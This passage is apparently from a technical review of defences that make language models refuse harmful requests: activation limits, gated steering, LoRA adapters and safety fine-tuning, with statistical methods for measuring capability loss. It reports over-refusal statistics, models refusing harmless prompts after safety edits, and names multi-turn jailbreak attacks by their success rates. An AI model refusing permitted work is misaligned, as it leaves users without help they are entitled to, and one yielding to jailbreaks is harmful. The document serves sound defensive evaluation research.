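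The matching is uncertain because, with 250 harmful prompts, a harmlessness of 90% has a margin of error of about 3.7 points. Method A loses 8 points of helpfulness as its harmlessness rises from 80 to 90, so an error of 3.7 points would shift its matched helpfulness by about 3. To estimate the uncertainty in the gap between the methods, the team can resample the prompts many times, redraw both curves each time and see how much the gap varies. The team also needs to repeat the comparison for each type of attack, because methods that are equally harmless against one attack may not be against another.

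### Losses that a total can hide

Dominance on total helpfulness can be misleading because a gain on one task can cancel a loss on another. The summed score that Lu and colleagues used to choose their cap has the same problem. It also adds up percentage changes, so a fall from 10% to 8% counts as much as a fall from 80% to 64%. Siu and colleagues avoid this second problem by using absolute points in their entanglement metric.

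Two of Lowet and Kurzeja's add-ons, both trained on the text about values, show how much an average can hide. The figures are changes in percentage points from one training run of each add-on.

| Add-on | MMLU | GSM8K | Coding | Tool calls | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes weights | −6.2 | +0.1 | −25.0 | −11.6 | −10.7 |
| Steers activations | −3.7 | −4.6 | −7.3 | −28.5 | −11.0 |

The averages are almost equal, but a programmer would much prefer the second add-on, and someone building an agent would prefer the first. A team that tested only knowledge and mathematics would have seen average losses of about 3 and 4 points and missed most of the damage.

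Evaluators can set a maximum acceptable drop in performance for each task before testing different activation limits, discard any setting that exceeds the maximum on any task, and draw trade-off curves from the rest.

### What to test

The next table covers the main areas a limit could damage. BigCodeBench has 1,140 programming tasks, graded by running the code. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard tests whether a model calls the right tool with the right inputs, or makes no call when no tool fits. DarkBench tests for manipulative behavior.

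| Area | Possible test | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU, plus questions with free-form answers | Missing or garbled facts |
| Mathematics | GSM8K with written working | Mistakes that build up over many steps |
| Coding | BigCodeBench | Small slips that stop a program from running |
| Tool use | Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard | Malformed or needless calls |
| Long answers | Reports and stories of several thousand tokens | Repetition, loss of the thread, failure to finish |
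| Conversation | Ten or more turns, some emotional or in character | Damage where the limit acts most |
| Calibration | Expected calibration error and Brier score | Overconfidence when accuracy hasn't changed |
| Over-refusal | XSTest, OR-Bench and everyday requests | Refusals of harmless prompts |
| Social behaviour | DarkBench | Flattery, favouritism towards brands |

Refusals need their own label in every row. Lowet and Kurzeja, for example, found that some add-ons trained directly on the chat model often refused coding tasks. When a model uses tools, its words and actions also need separate labels. Bonás and colleagues count a harmful tool call as a violation even if the model says in the same response that it refuses.

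### Broken answers can pass as safe ones

A model that writes nonsense in reply to a harmful request hasn't helped anyone do harm, so a judge may mark the reply as harmless. Lowet and Kurzeja, for example, count a jailbreak as successful only if the answer is specific and convincing. This rule is sensible for measuring harm, but it gives a good score to an edit that wrecks the model. Suppose an edited model refuses 130 of 200 harmful requests, writes gibberish in reply to 50 and gives harmful help with 20. The judge would mark 90% of its replies as harmless, but only 65% would be proper refusals.

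Broken replies therefore need a separate category. Software can flag those that repeat long phrases or reach the length limit, and a person can check a sample of the rest. The same replies should count as failures in ability tests. Lowet and Kurzeja left out the average for one add-on that made Llama produce degenerate text on agent tasks, and the mathematics score for another that kept a model reasoning until it reached the limit. They disclose both omissions, but leaving such results out of a chart hides the cases where the edit did the most damage. Replies that the judge fails to label can also distort the results, and Bonás and colleagues keep them on record without counting them as safe.

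Scoring software can mark a correct answer wrong because it fails to find the answer in the text. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from a model's GSM8K solutions, and the model's measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. If an edit makes a model present its answers differently, scoring with a strict rule could show a large loss of mathematical ability where there was none. Scoring the answers with both a strict and a lenient rule would reveal this error.

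### What to record inside the model

A limit may affect activations far less on well-defined benchmark tasks than in emotional conversations. A team should therefore log how often the limit takes effect for each layer and kind of text, and the average and largest distances it moves an activation.

The model's output probabilities can also reveal a disturbance that leaves scores unchanged. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which Siu and colleagues used to discard disruptive edits. If the unedited model gives the next token w a probability P(w), and the edited model gives it Q(w), then

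KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) · ln(P(w)/Q(w))

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose three words have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% before the edit, and 60%, 30% and 10% after it. The three terms are 0.108, −0.081 and 0, so the divergence is 0.027.

Both models have to read the same text for the divergence between them to be a useful measure. If each wrote its own answer, the answers would soon differ, and the divergence would partly reflect the different wording. One solution is to have the unedited model answer some benign requests, feed those answers to both models, and compute the divergence at every token. This doesn't measure how one changed word alters the rest of an answer, but tests with long answers do.

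The average divergence, like the mean push per token, can hide large, rare changes, so it is worth reporting the 99th percentile and the maximum too. A large divergence doesn't by itself prove damage.

### Margins of error

A benchmark is a sample of the questions someone could have asked, so chance affects the score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting a standard error with every score. For questions marked right or wrong, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times as large. At 70% accuracy on 1,400 questions, the margin is 2.4 points. For a refusal rate of 20% on 250 harmless prompts, it is 5 points, so the true rate could be 15% or 25%.

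The formula assumes the questions are independent. Several questions about one passage, or one question in several languages, provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions. In one reading test that Miller examined, accounting for this tripled the standard error. The same problem arises with several turns of one conversation.

The formula usually gives margins that are much too narrow in small tests, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) showed for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. As an extreme example, the formula gives a margin of zero when a model refuses none of 250 harmless prompts, even though a model with a true refusal rate of 1.2% would produce the same result about one time in twenty.

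Collecting several answers to each question also helps, because it averages out the randomness of sampling. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. He advises against lowering the temperature instead, since that changes the behaviour being tested and can make scores noisier.

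Collecting more answers to the same questions can't make up for a narrow set of questions. Newer guidance from the US standards agency NIST, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), uses statistical models to estimate how hard each question is and where the variation in scores comes from. According to the trade publication Executive Gov, the guidance distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Accuracy on the wider population matters more for a safety edit, because users won't ask the benchmark's questions.

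### Detecting a drop and ruling one out

The edited and unedited models answer the same questions, so a *paired test* can compare them question by question. Suppose the unedited model gets 70% of 1,400 questions right and the edited model gets 68%. If the two runs were independent, the 2-point drop would have a margin of error of 3.4 points and look like noise. But if the edit turned 84 right answers wrong and 56 wrong answers right, and left the other 1,260 outcomes unchanged, the margin of error is only 1.7 points, which is smaller than the drop.

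Kübler and colleagues recommend an exact version of this test. If the edit did no net harm, each of the 140 changed outcomes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of getting at least 84 heads in 140 tosses is about 1%, so the drop is probably real. Kübler and colleagues also estimate that ignoring the pairing typically makes the uncertainty look about 2.2 times as large as it is.

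A paired analysis could change how we interpret some published results. Lowet and Kurzeja report that refusal steering lowered coding accuracy by 1.9 points, with an unpaired margin of error of 4.1 points. If the steering changed the outcome on 10% of the tasks, the paired margin would be about 1.8 points, and the loss would be just statistically significant.

Finding no significant drop doesn't show that the drop is small. To show that, a team needs a *non-inferiority test*, in which it sets the largest acceptable drop in advance and checks whether the data rule out anything larger. Both tests in the next table find the same 2-point drop, and the acceptable limit is 4 points.

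| | 1,400 questions | 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that became wrong | 84 | 12 |
| Wrong answers that became right | 56 | 8 |
| Probability of a result this bad if there is no net harm | 1% | 25% |
| Upper limit on the drop, at 95% confidence | 3.4 points | 5.7 points |
| Drop shown to be under 4 points? | Yes | No |

The larger test shows a drop that is statistically significant but acceptable. The smaller test finds no significant drop, but it can't rule out an unacceptable one. Reporting only "no significant loss" for the smaller test would make its edit look safer, although the evidence for its safety is weaker.

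The upper limit in the table is the observed drop plus 1.645 standard errors. It lets readers decide for themselves whether the loss is acceptable. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) similarly gives the tightest limit its data support instead of a pass or fail, since a result can pass only because the limit is generous. In *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, paired tests found differences between the languages for four models, but all the differences were within a 10-point limit. That limit may be reasonable for comparing puzzles, but few operators would accept a 10-point loss from a safety edit.

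The number of questions needed depends on how often outcomes change. Singh gives the formula

n = (2.49·√d/m)²

where d is the share of questions whose outcome changes and m is the limit, both written as fractions. It assumes that the true drop is zero and gives an 80% chance of passing. Using typical values of d for compressed models, a 2-point limit takes about 2,164 questions on MMLU and 1,184 on GSM8K, and halving the limit to 1 point multiplies either number by four. Activation edits may change more or fewer outcomes, so a team should measure d for its own edit. Singh presents these as numbers for showing that a score has moved by less than the limit in either direction, but the formula fits the one-sided question about drops. The two-sided version needs about 39% more questions.

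The share of questions whose outcome changes is worth reporting separately from accuracy. Among 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals, Singh found 145 with exactly the same accuracy, and in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. He also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none had stated in advance how much loss would be acceptable.

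When a team tests for drops in ability, each added benchmark raises the chance of a false alarm. If it runs ten benchmarks and counts any drop with a p-value below 0.05, an edit that does nothing still has about a 40% chance of triggering at least one false alarm. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a ranking of nine models on MMLU and found that 3 of the 8 gaps between neighbouring models were no longer significant after correcting for all 36 pairwise comparisons.

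A team that requires an edit to pass a non-inferiority test on all ten benchmarks doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons, because one unacceptable loss is enough to fail the edit. The danger is that the team will reject a harmless edit. If each test has an 80% chance of passing a harmless edit and the tests are independent, the edit passes all ten only 11% of the time. Raising that to about 80% requires a 98% chance on each benchmark, which takes more than twice as many questions.

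## Hard limits compared with soft steering and fine-tuning

An operator who wants a safer model can also steer it softly or fine-tune it. Most edits made while the model runs replace an activation h with h + s·v, where v is a direction and s is the amount added along it. They differ in how s depends on h.

| Edit | Amount added along v | When it changes an activation |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | α | Always |
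| Clamp | c − h·v | Unless the component already equals c |
| Ceiling | −max(0, h·v − τ) | When the component exceeds τ |
| Step gate | α if a test is met, otherwise 0 | When the test is met |
| ReLU gate | α·max(0, w·h + b) | When w·h + b is positive |

The ReLU gate takes its name from the function max(0, ·). Training sets the vector w, which the gate reads, and the constant b.

A ceiling is a ReLU gate with w = v, b = −τ and α = −1. If the component is 10 and τ is 5, the ceiling subtracts 5. Changing α to −0.5 turns this hard limit into soft steering. The edit then subtracts only 2.5 and leaves the component at 7.5, so it no longer imposes a limit, but it keeps some of the differences between large values.

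Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, usually at many layers, so it can affect every input and has no single direction v. *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that leaves each weight matrix W unchanged and trains two smaller matrices, A and B. For an input x, the layer computes Wx + αBAx. An operator who keeps the update αBA separate from W can vary α while the model runs, as with steering. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that merging the update into W removes the extra computation but is impractical for a service that needs several different updates. After merging or ordinary fine-tuning, the operator can change the strength only by loading different weights.

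### Gated steering

Adding a refusal direction to every activation makes a model refuse harmless requests along with harmful ones. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, add the direction only when the model's activations suggest that the prompt is harmful. Their edit is

h′ = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h))·αv

where v is the refusal direction, c is a second vector that marks harmful prompts, and proj_c h is the part of h along c. The function f is 1 if the cosine similarity passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. The similarity simplifies to |h·c|/(‖h‖‖c‖), so it measures how closely the activation lines up with c, whether it points towards c or away from it. (In practice, the researchers apply a tanh function to the projection first.) Once the test is met, the model adds αv at every later step, so a false alarm can affect the rest of the answer.

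To find c, the researchers compared activations on 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts with activations on ordinary instructions from Alpaca. They then searched for the layer, threshold and direction of comparison that best separated the two groups. The next table gives refusal rates before and after gated steering on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new Alpaca instructions.

| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
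|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

For comparison, Llama 2 13B, which had extensive safety training, refused 88.4% of the harmful prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones with no steering. On this test, the gate brought weaker models to about the same level without changing their weights.

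The harmless half of the test is easy, though, because its instructions come from the same collection that the researchers used to build the gate, and few of them sound dangerous. The results therefore don't show how the gate would handle harmless questions that do sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. In *SteeringSafety*, gating worked well for refusal but did worse than the alternatives for bias. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, Qwen's gate would still block about 49 more harmless requests for each extra harmful one it stopped.

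A ReLU gate barely steers a harmless prompt that lands just over the threshold. Suppose a gate opens when its reading exceeds 4. For readings of 3.9, 4.1 and 8, a step gate of strength 3 adds 0, 3 and 3, whereas a ReLU gate of strength 1 adds 0, 0.1 and 4. *FineSteer* (2026) also separates the decision to steer from the choice of how to steer. It criticises an earlier method, AlphaSteer, for needing 12,000 general queries to learn when to steer, which could rule AlphaSteer out for an operator with little data.

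### Constitutional adapters

Lowet and Kurzeja made the most informative comparison. They tested constant steering, ReLU-gated steering, LoRA and prompts on the same model, but not a clamp or a cap.

Claude Opus 5 wrote two collections, each with about 18,000 documents and roughly 45 million tokens. The first collection drew on Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, which sets out the values it wants them to have. The documents in this collection are stories about an AI that behaves well and conversations in which an AI advises someone facing a dilemma. The second collection, a control, drew on an invented handbook of careful work and covers subjects such as gardening, travel and home repair, with no ethical content. Neither collection contains jailbreaks.

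For each collection, the researchers trained a LoRA with about 213,000 parameters and a ReLU steer with about 164,000 on a Qwen model with over 4 billion. They then subtracted the version trained on the control from the version trained on the constitution and called the results "constitutional adapters". Both versions learn the style and format of machine-written documents, but only the constitution version learns the values, so the subtraction should remove much of what the two share.

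The subtraction is exact for LoRA because the difference between two weight updates is another weight update. With ReLU gates, the researchers had to subtract the outputs instead of the parameters. For example, if two gates that write along the same direction have readings of 3 and −1, their outputs are 3 and 0, which differ by 3. Subtracting the parameters first would give a reading of 4 and an output of 4.

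The benefit of subtracting the control versions doesn't seem to come from reversing a tendency to comply. The control versions made the model easier to jailbreak, so subtracting them might just have increased refusals indirectly. Lowet and Kurzeja checked this by applying the control versions with a strength of −1, and found that this weakened the model's defences too. The control steer's directions were also almost perpendicular to the refusal direction.

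The table shows changes in percentage points from the undefended model. The last two rows are averages over three training runs. "Attacks stopped" is an average over two attacks that spread a harmful request across several turns.

| Defence | Attacks stopped | Safe XSTest prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K | Coding | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety prompt | +4.1 | +5.3 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −1.4 | −1.4 |
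| Constant refusal steering | +7.6 | +10.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −1.9 | −0.9 |
| ReLU steer, difference | +29.7 | +20.8 | −2.9 | −4.6 | −7.7 | −13.1 |
| LoRA, difference | +30.1 | +19.3 | −4.2 | −2.2 | −20.8 | −14.3 |

The two adapters stopped about four times as many extra attacks as refusal steering did. But 97% of these attacks succeeded against the undefended model, and about two thirds still succeeded with the LoRA adapter.

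Lowet and Kurzeja report that refusal steering and both adapters increased refusals of harmless prompts by 10 to 18 points. That range probably understates the problem. On one of their two tests, the hard subset of OR-Bench, the undefended model already refused 76.4% of prompts, so the rate could rise by at most 23.6 points. On XSTest, which started at 5%, the LoRA adapter's increase ranged from 7 to 35 points across the three training runs. A team would have to test each trained adapter, because the training recipe alone doesn't determine how much refusals increase.

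They describe the loss in knowledge and mathematics as little or none. It is small compared with the losses in coding and tool use, but it is probably real, because the LoRA adapter lowered MMLU scores by 4.0 to 4.4 points in every run, with a margin of error of 2.4. Subtraction reduced the side effects. The ReLU steer trained only on the constitution lost 29 points on tool use, compared with 13 after subtraction.

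The LoRA adapter outperformed refusal steering at every strength, and the ReLU adapter did so at strengths of 1 and above, but this comparison counts only multi-turn attacks stopped and harmless requests refused, not ability. At its standard strength, the LoRA adapter lowered the coding score by 21 points, from 45.8%, while refusal steering lowered it by about 2. A company that runs a coding assistant could reasonably prefer refusal steering, even though it stops fewer attacks.

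In a simulated office, the undefended model leaked embarrassing information in 39% of its responses, and the adapters almost eliminated these leaks. But a leak counted only if it appeared in the model's tool calls, so a model that used tools badly could leak less for that reason alone. The ReLU steer trained on careful work, with no ethical content, lowered tool-use scores by 33 points and cut leaks by 24 points. The control LoRA damaged tool use much less and didn't reduce leaks at all, which fits this explanation. Broken tool use could therefore account for part of the ReLU adapter's apparent improvement, but probably for little of the LoRA adapter's.

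Lowet and Kurzeja also tested three other model families, where the effects were somewhat smaller and less consistent.

### Steering only during training

Developers can also steer a model during fine-tuning and stop before anyone uses it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, which are directions for character traits such as a tendency to flatter. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a persona vector as the difference between average activations on answers that show the trait and answers that don't. Subtracting a multiple of the vector while the model runs suppresses the trait.

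The training version, called preventative steering, adds the vector for the unwanted trait so that the weights don't have to change to produce the trait. Suppose a model's component along the vector is normally 3, and the model fits a set of training examples best when the component is 8. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights until the component reached 8. If steering supplies the extra 5 during training, the weights don't need to change to raise the component, so it is still 3 when the steering stops.

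Chen and colleagues reported that suppressing traits at run time lowered MMLU scores, whereas preventative steering preserved them better. This is plausible, because preventative steering is applied only during training and leaves no edit to disturb ordinary requests. But it only stops a model from learning a trait from a particular set of examples. It can't counter a new jailbreak, and changing its strength requires retraining the model.

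Hard limits can also be applied during training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) compares preventative steering with concept ablation fine-tuning, which projects a direction out while the model trains. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) trained a LoRA to make a model describe behaviours that earlier fine-tuning had hidden in it. They set a floor on cos(h, s), where s is a direction for coherent English, by adding the penalty max(0, τ − cos(h, s)), which is zero when the cosine is at or above τ.

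This penalty lets the model go below τ if doing so helps enough with the rest of its training, which a hard floor would not allow, but it also lets the weights adapt to the constraint. Removing the penalty made the self-reports collapse, and applying the same ingredients as run-time steering did not reproduce the effect on the one dataset tried. The experiment concerns self-reports, so it is only suggestive for safety, but training a limit into the model might avoid some of the damage caused by imposing it after training.

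### What safety training costs

Some side effects of fine-tuning are as large as those of run-time edits. In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied five training methods to defend Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B against multi-turn attacks.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Preference tuning trains it to favour a refusal over a harmful answer. Gradient ascent makes harmful answers less likely. *Circuit breakers* change the model's activations by training its weights. Training continues until the activations on harmful exchanges are roughly perpendicular to the original ones, while a second objective keeps the activations on safe exchanges close to their original values.

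X-Boundary adds a third objective to circuit breakers. It pushes the activations for refusals away from those for borderline harmless exchanges, such as a question about the health effects of methamphetamine. The table averages results over the three models, three attacks and four over-refusal tests. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems.

| Training method | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused | GSM8K | HumanEval |
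|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 9.9% | 68.4% | 58.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.7% | 43.3% | 64.7% | 53.1% |
| Preference tuning | 22.4% | 26.7% | 66.6% | 57.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 18.4% | 46.0% | 68.0% | 58.7% |
| Circuit breakers | 10.9% | 37.2% | 68.5% | 58.1% |
| X-Boundary | 12.4% | 15.5% | 68.2% | 59.2% |

Circuit breakers gave the most protection and barely affected mathematics or coding, but they nearly quadrupled refusals of harmless prompts. X-Boundary protected the models almost as well and caused far fewer of these refusals. Supervised fine-tuning did worse than circuit breakers on every measure. MMLU scores changed by less than one point on average under every method, so they would not have shown any of these differences.

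Some large failures don't show up in the averages. After gradient ascent, Qwen refused 70% of harmless prompts, so its resistance to attacks may have come largely from refusing indiscriminately. Supervised fine-tuning cut Mistral's HumanEval score from 34.8% to 27.4%. The drop is only 12 of the test's 164 problems, but the other two models' scores fell as well.

Lu, Liu and colleagues attribute over-refusal to a blurred boundary between harmful and borderline activations. Their results support this, since adding the separation objective to circuit breakers reduced over-refusal in all three models. A training objective can specify which activations to leave unchanged, while a fixed clamp applies the same rule to harmful and harmless requests. However, X-Boundary's training data include borderline harmless prompts, and part of its advantage could come from their similarity to the over-refusal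 tests.

These three models don't write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so the table may understate the capability loss for models that do. Lowet and Kurzeja tested GSM8K with thinking switched on, and their adapters lowered the score by 2 to 5 points on average. Each run used 200 problems and had a margin of error of about 4 or 5 points, so the true loss could be close to zero or well above that average. The undefended model also solved 96% of these problems, so the test can't measure the loss on harder problems with longer solutions.

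### CorrSteer and "half the side effects"

*CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) is a form of soft steering that selects SAE features whose values correlate with correct answers, then adds their directions to the activations while the model writes. According to its project page (2025), it has half the side effects of fine-tuning. The paper defines the *side effect ratio* as the share of changed answers that went from right to wrong. The figures below are for Gemma 2 2B. The pruned version keeps only features that improved results in a validation test.

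| Test | CorrSteer, one feature per layer | CorrSteer, pruned | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| GSM8K | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The claim of half the side effects holds only for MMLU. On MMLU-Pro the ratios are nearly the same, and on GSM8K the unpruned version did worse than fine-tuning. The pruned version had a lower ratio than fine-tuning on all three tests, but only slightly on two of them. The paper gives no fine-tuning results for the safety tests.

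On MMLU, the ratio understates CorrSteer's advantage, because the unpruned version matched fine-tuning's net gain with about a sixth as many new errors. It corrected 697 answers and spoiled 182, a net gain of 515, while fine-tuning corrected 1,616 and spoiled 1,108, a net gain of 508.

But these errors occur on the same test that the edit is supposed to improve, so the ratio doesn't measure damage to other abilities, such as worse coding after an edit meant to increase refusals.

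In a separate safety experiment, steering towards refusal at the default strength raised refusals of harmful requests from 46% to 60% and refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 2% to 22%, while lowering MMLU by only 0.2 points. Cho and colleagues call this setting Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other setting improves one measure without worsening another. Half that strength is also Pareto-optimal, with 55% of harmful requests and 9% of safe prompts refused. Going from half to default strength added about 6 percentage points to refusals of harmful requests and about 12 to refusals of safe prompts. At double strength the model broke down, and refusals of harmful requests fell to 7.5%.

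### Attempts to compare all three

No study seems to have tested a hard limit, soft steering and fine-tuning for harmlessness on the same model with the same tests, so rankings drawn from separate papers are indirect. For example, an attack called ActorAttack succeeded on 95% of requests against Lowet and Kurzeja's undefended Qwen model, and the LoRA adapter cut that rate by 36 percentage points. In the X-Boundary experiments, the attack succeeded on 76% of requests against the undefended Qwen, and supervised fine-tuning cut that rate by 55 points. The models, attackers and judges all differed, so these figures can't show which defence is stronger.

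Wu and colleagues come closest to a three-way test. They trained steering vectors, LoRAs and a related type of add-on for four Gemma models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters. To make a model avoid a concept, their steering vectors use

h′ = h − (max(0, h·w)/‖w‖²)·w

which is a ceiling of zero on the component along w. To make it mention the concept, they add a multiple of w. The training thus covers a hard limit and soft steering with the same vector. But the target is a concept such as apple trees, and the LoRAs suppress concepts with negative strengths instead of a ceiling. Their training method narrowed the gap between these edits and prompting when the aim was to mention a concept. For suppression, it also resisted attacks that defeated a prompt.

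Meek and colleagues compared ceilings, floors, addition and a prompt on one model, but did not test a fine-tuned version. They trained some of their directions with the ceiling already in place, so that those directions would suit it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* compares three steering rules on Llama 3.3 70B. The fixed-strength rule harmed general ability most, with scores below the unedited model's on all three benchmarks. A selective rule called StMP stayed within about 3 points of the unedited model on MMLU. These results favour selective over fixed-strength steering on that model, although another selective rule, StTP, lost 16 points when used to increase honesty.

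Direct comparisons of steering with LoRA have given mixed results. In *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), steering made Llama 3.1 8B more truthful than LoRA did when both had few examples, and it reduced general ability less. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) reports larger gains in honesty from steering than from LoRA on two models. But Wu and colleagues write that run-time edits consistently do worse than prompting and fine-tuning on AxBench, a large test of steering towards concepts.

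The amount of data explains some of this, since a few hundred examples may be enough to estimate a direction but not to train a good LoRA. Researchers also tend to put more effort into tuning their own method than the ones they compare it with. Small tests also make the comparisons noisy. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) compares two kinds of steering with two kinds of fine-tuning on 11 tasks, but it uses 50 test prompts per task, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of 14 points.

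Even after a fair test on one model, the methods might rank differently on others. Raj found that the usable range of steering strengths depends on the behaviour, the direction, the layer, the model and how much loss of ability is acceptable.

### When each approach makes sense

A hard limit suits an operator who needs to guarantee that a component stays within a range, at least at the layer where the limit acts. The case for using one is strongest when the range is close to the model's normal values, as with the floor that Lu, Gallagher and colleagues placed on the Assistant Axis. The case is weak when the operator wants behaviour the model rarely shows, because the limit then has to change ordinary activations by a large amount, as the refusal clamp on Phi-3 Mini did.

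Constant addition is the simplest option and preserves the differences between activations. At a low strength it can cause little capability loss. In Lowet and Kurzeja's tests, refusal steering lowered scores by at most 2 points on any ability, but it did little against determined attackers. Constant addition best suits a mild adjustment that the operator wants on every request, such as a slightly more cautious tone.

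Gated steering works better when the requests to be refused are easy to tell apart from everything else. Lee and colleagues restricted a model to a single subject more effectively when that subject was further in meaning from the others. A gate might therefore suit a chatbot that should never give legal advice, provided its other topics aren't close to law. A gate for harmful requests in general is harder to get right, because many harmless requests resemble harmful ones.

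LoRA and other small trained add-ons are worth the extra effort if attackers adapt over a long conversation, where Lowet and Kurzeja found the add-ons' largest advantage. The add-ons need training data, and the coding results show that the operator must test far more than knowledge and mathematics. They can also be moved between closely related models. Lowet and Kurzeja trained most of theirs on a base model, before its chat training, and applied them to the finished chat model without adjustment.

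Full fine-tuning makes sense for a permanent change that should apply to every user. It adds no computation at run time, and training can include examples of what the model should keep doing. Like a LoRA merged into the weights, it still works when someone else runs the model, although that person could weaken the protection with further training. A run-time edit is lost unless they choose to apply it. Mistakes are harder to correct with fine-tuning, since reducing over-refusal means another round of training.

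These approaches can be combined. Cho and colleagues note that steering can be added to a fine-tuned model, and *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* reports that the benefits of steering persist alongside LoRA. An operator could train a model for modest resistance to attacks with little over-refusal, then apply stronger steering or a LoRA adapter only in suspicious conversations, as Lowet and Kurzeja suggest. If a monitor flagged 1% of harmless conversations and the adapter raised the refusal rate in those by 19 percentage points, the refusal rate across all harmless conversations would rise by only 0.19 points. However, the adapter would protect only against attacks that the monitor detected in time, and multi-turn attacks often begin with an innocent question.
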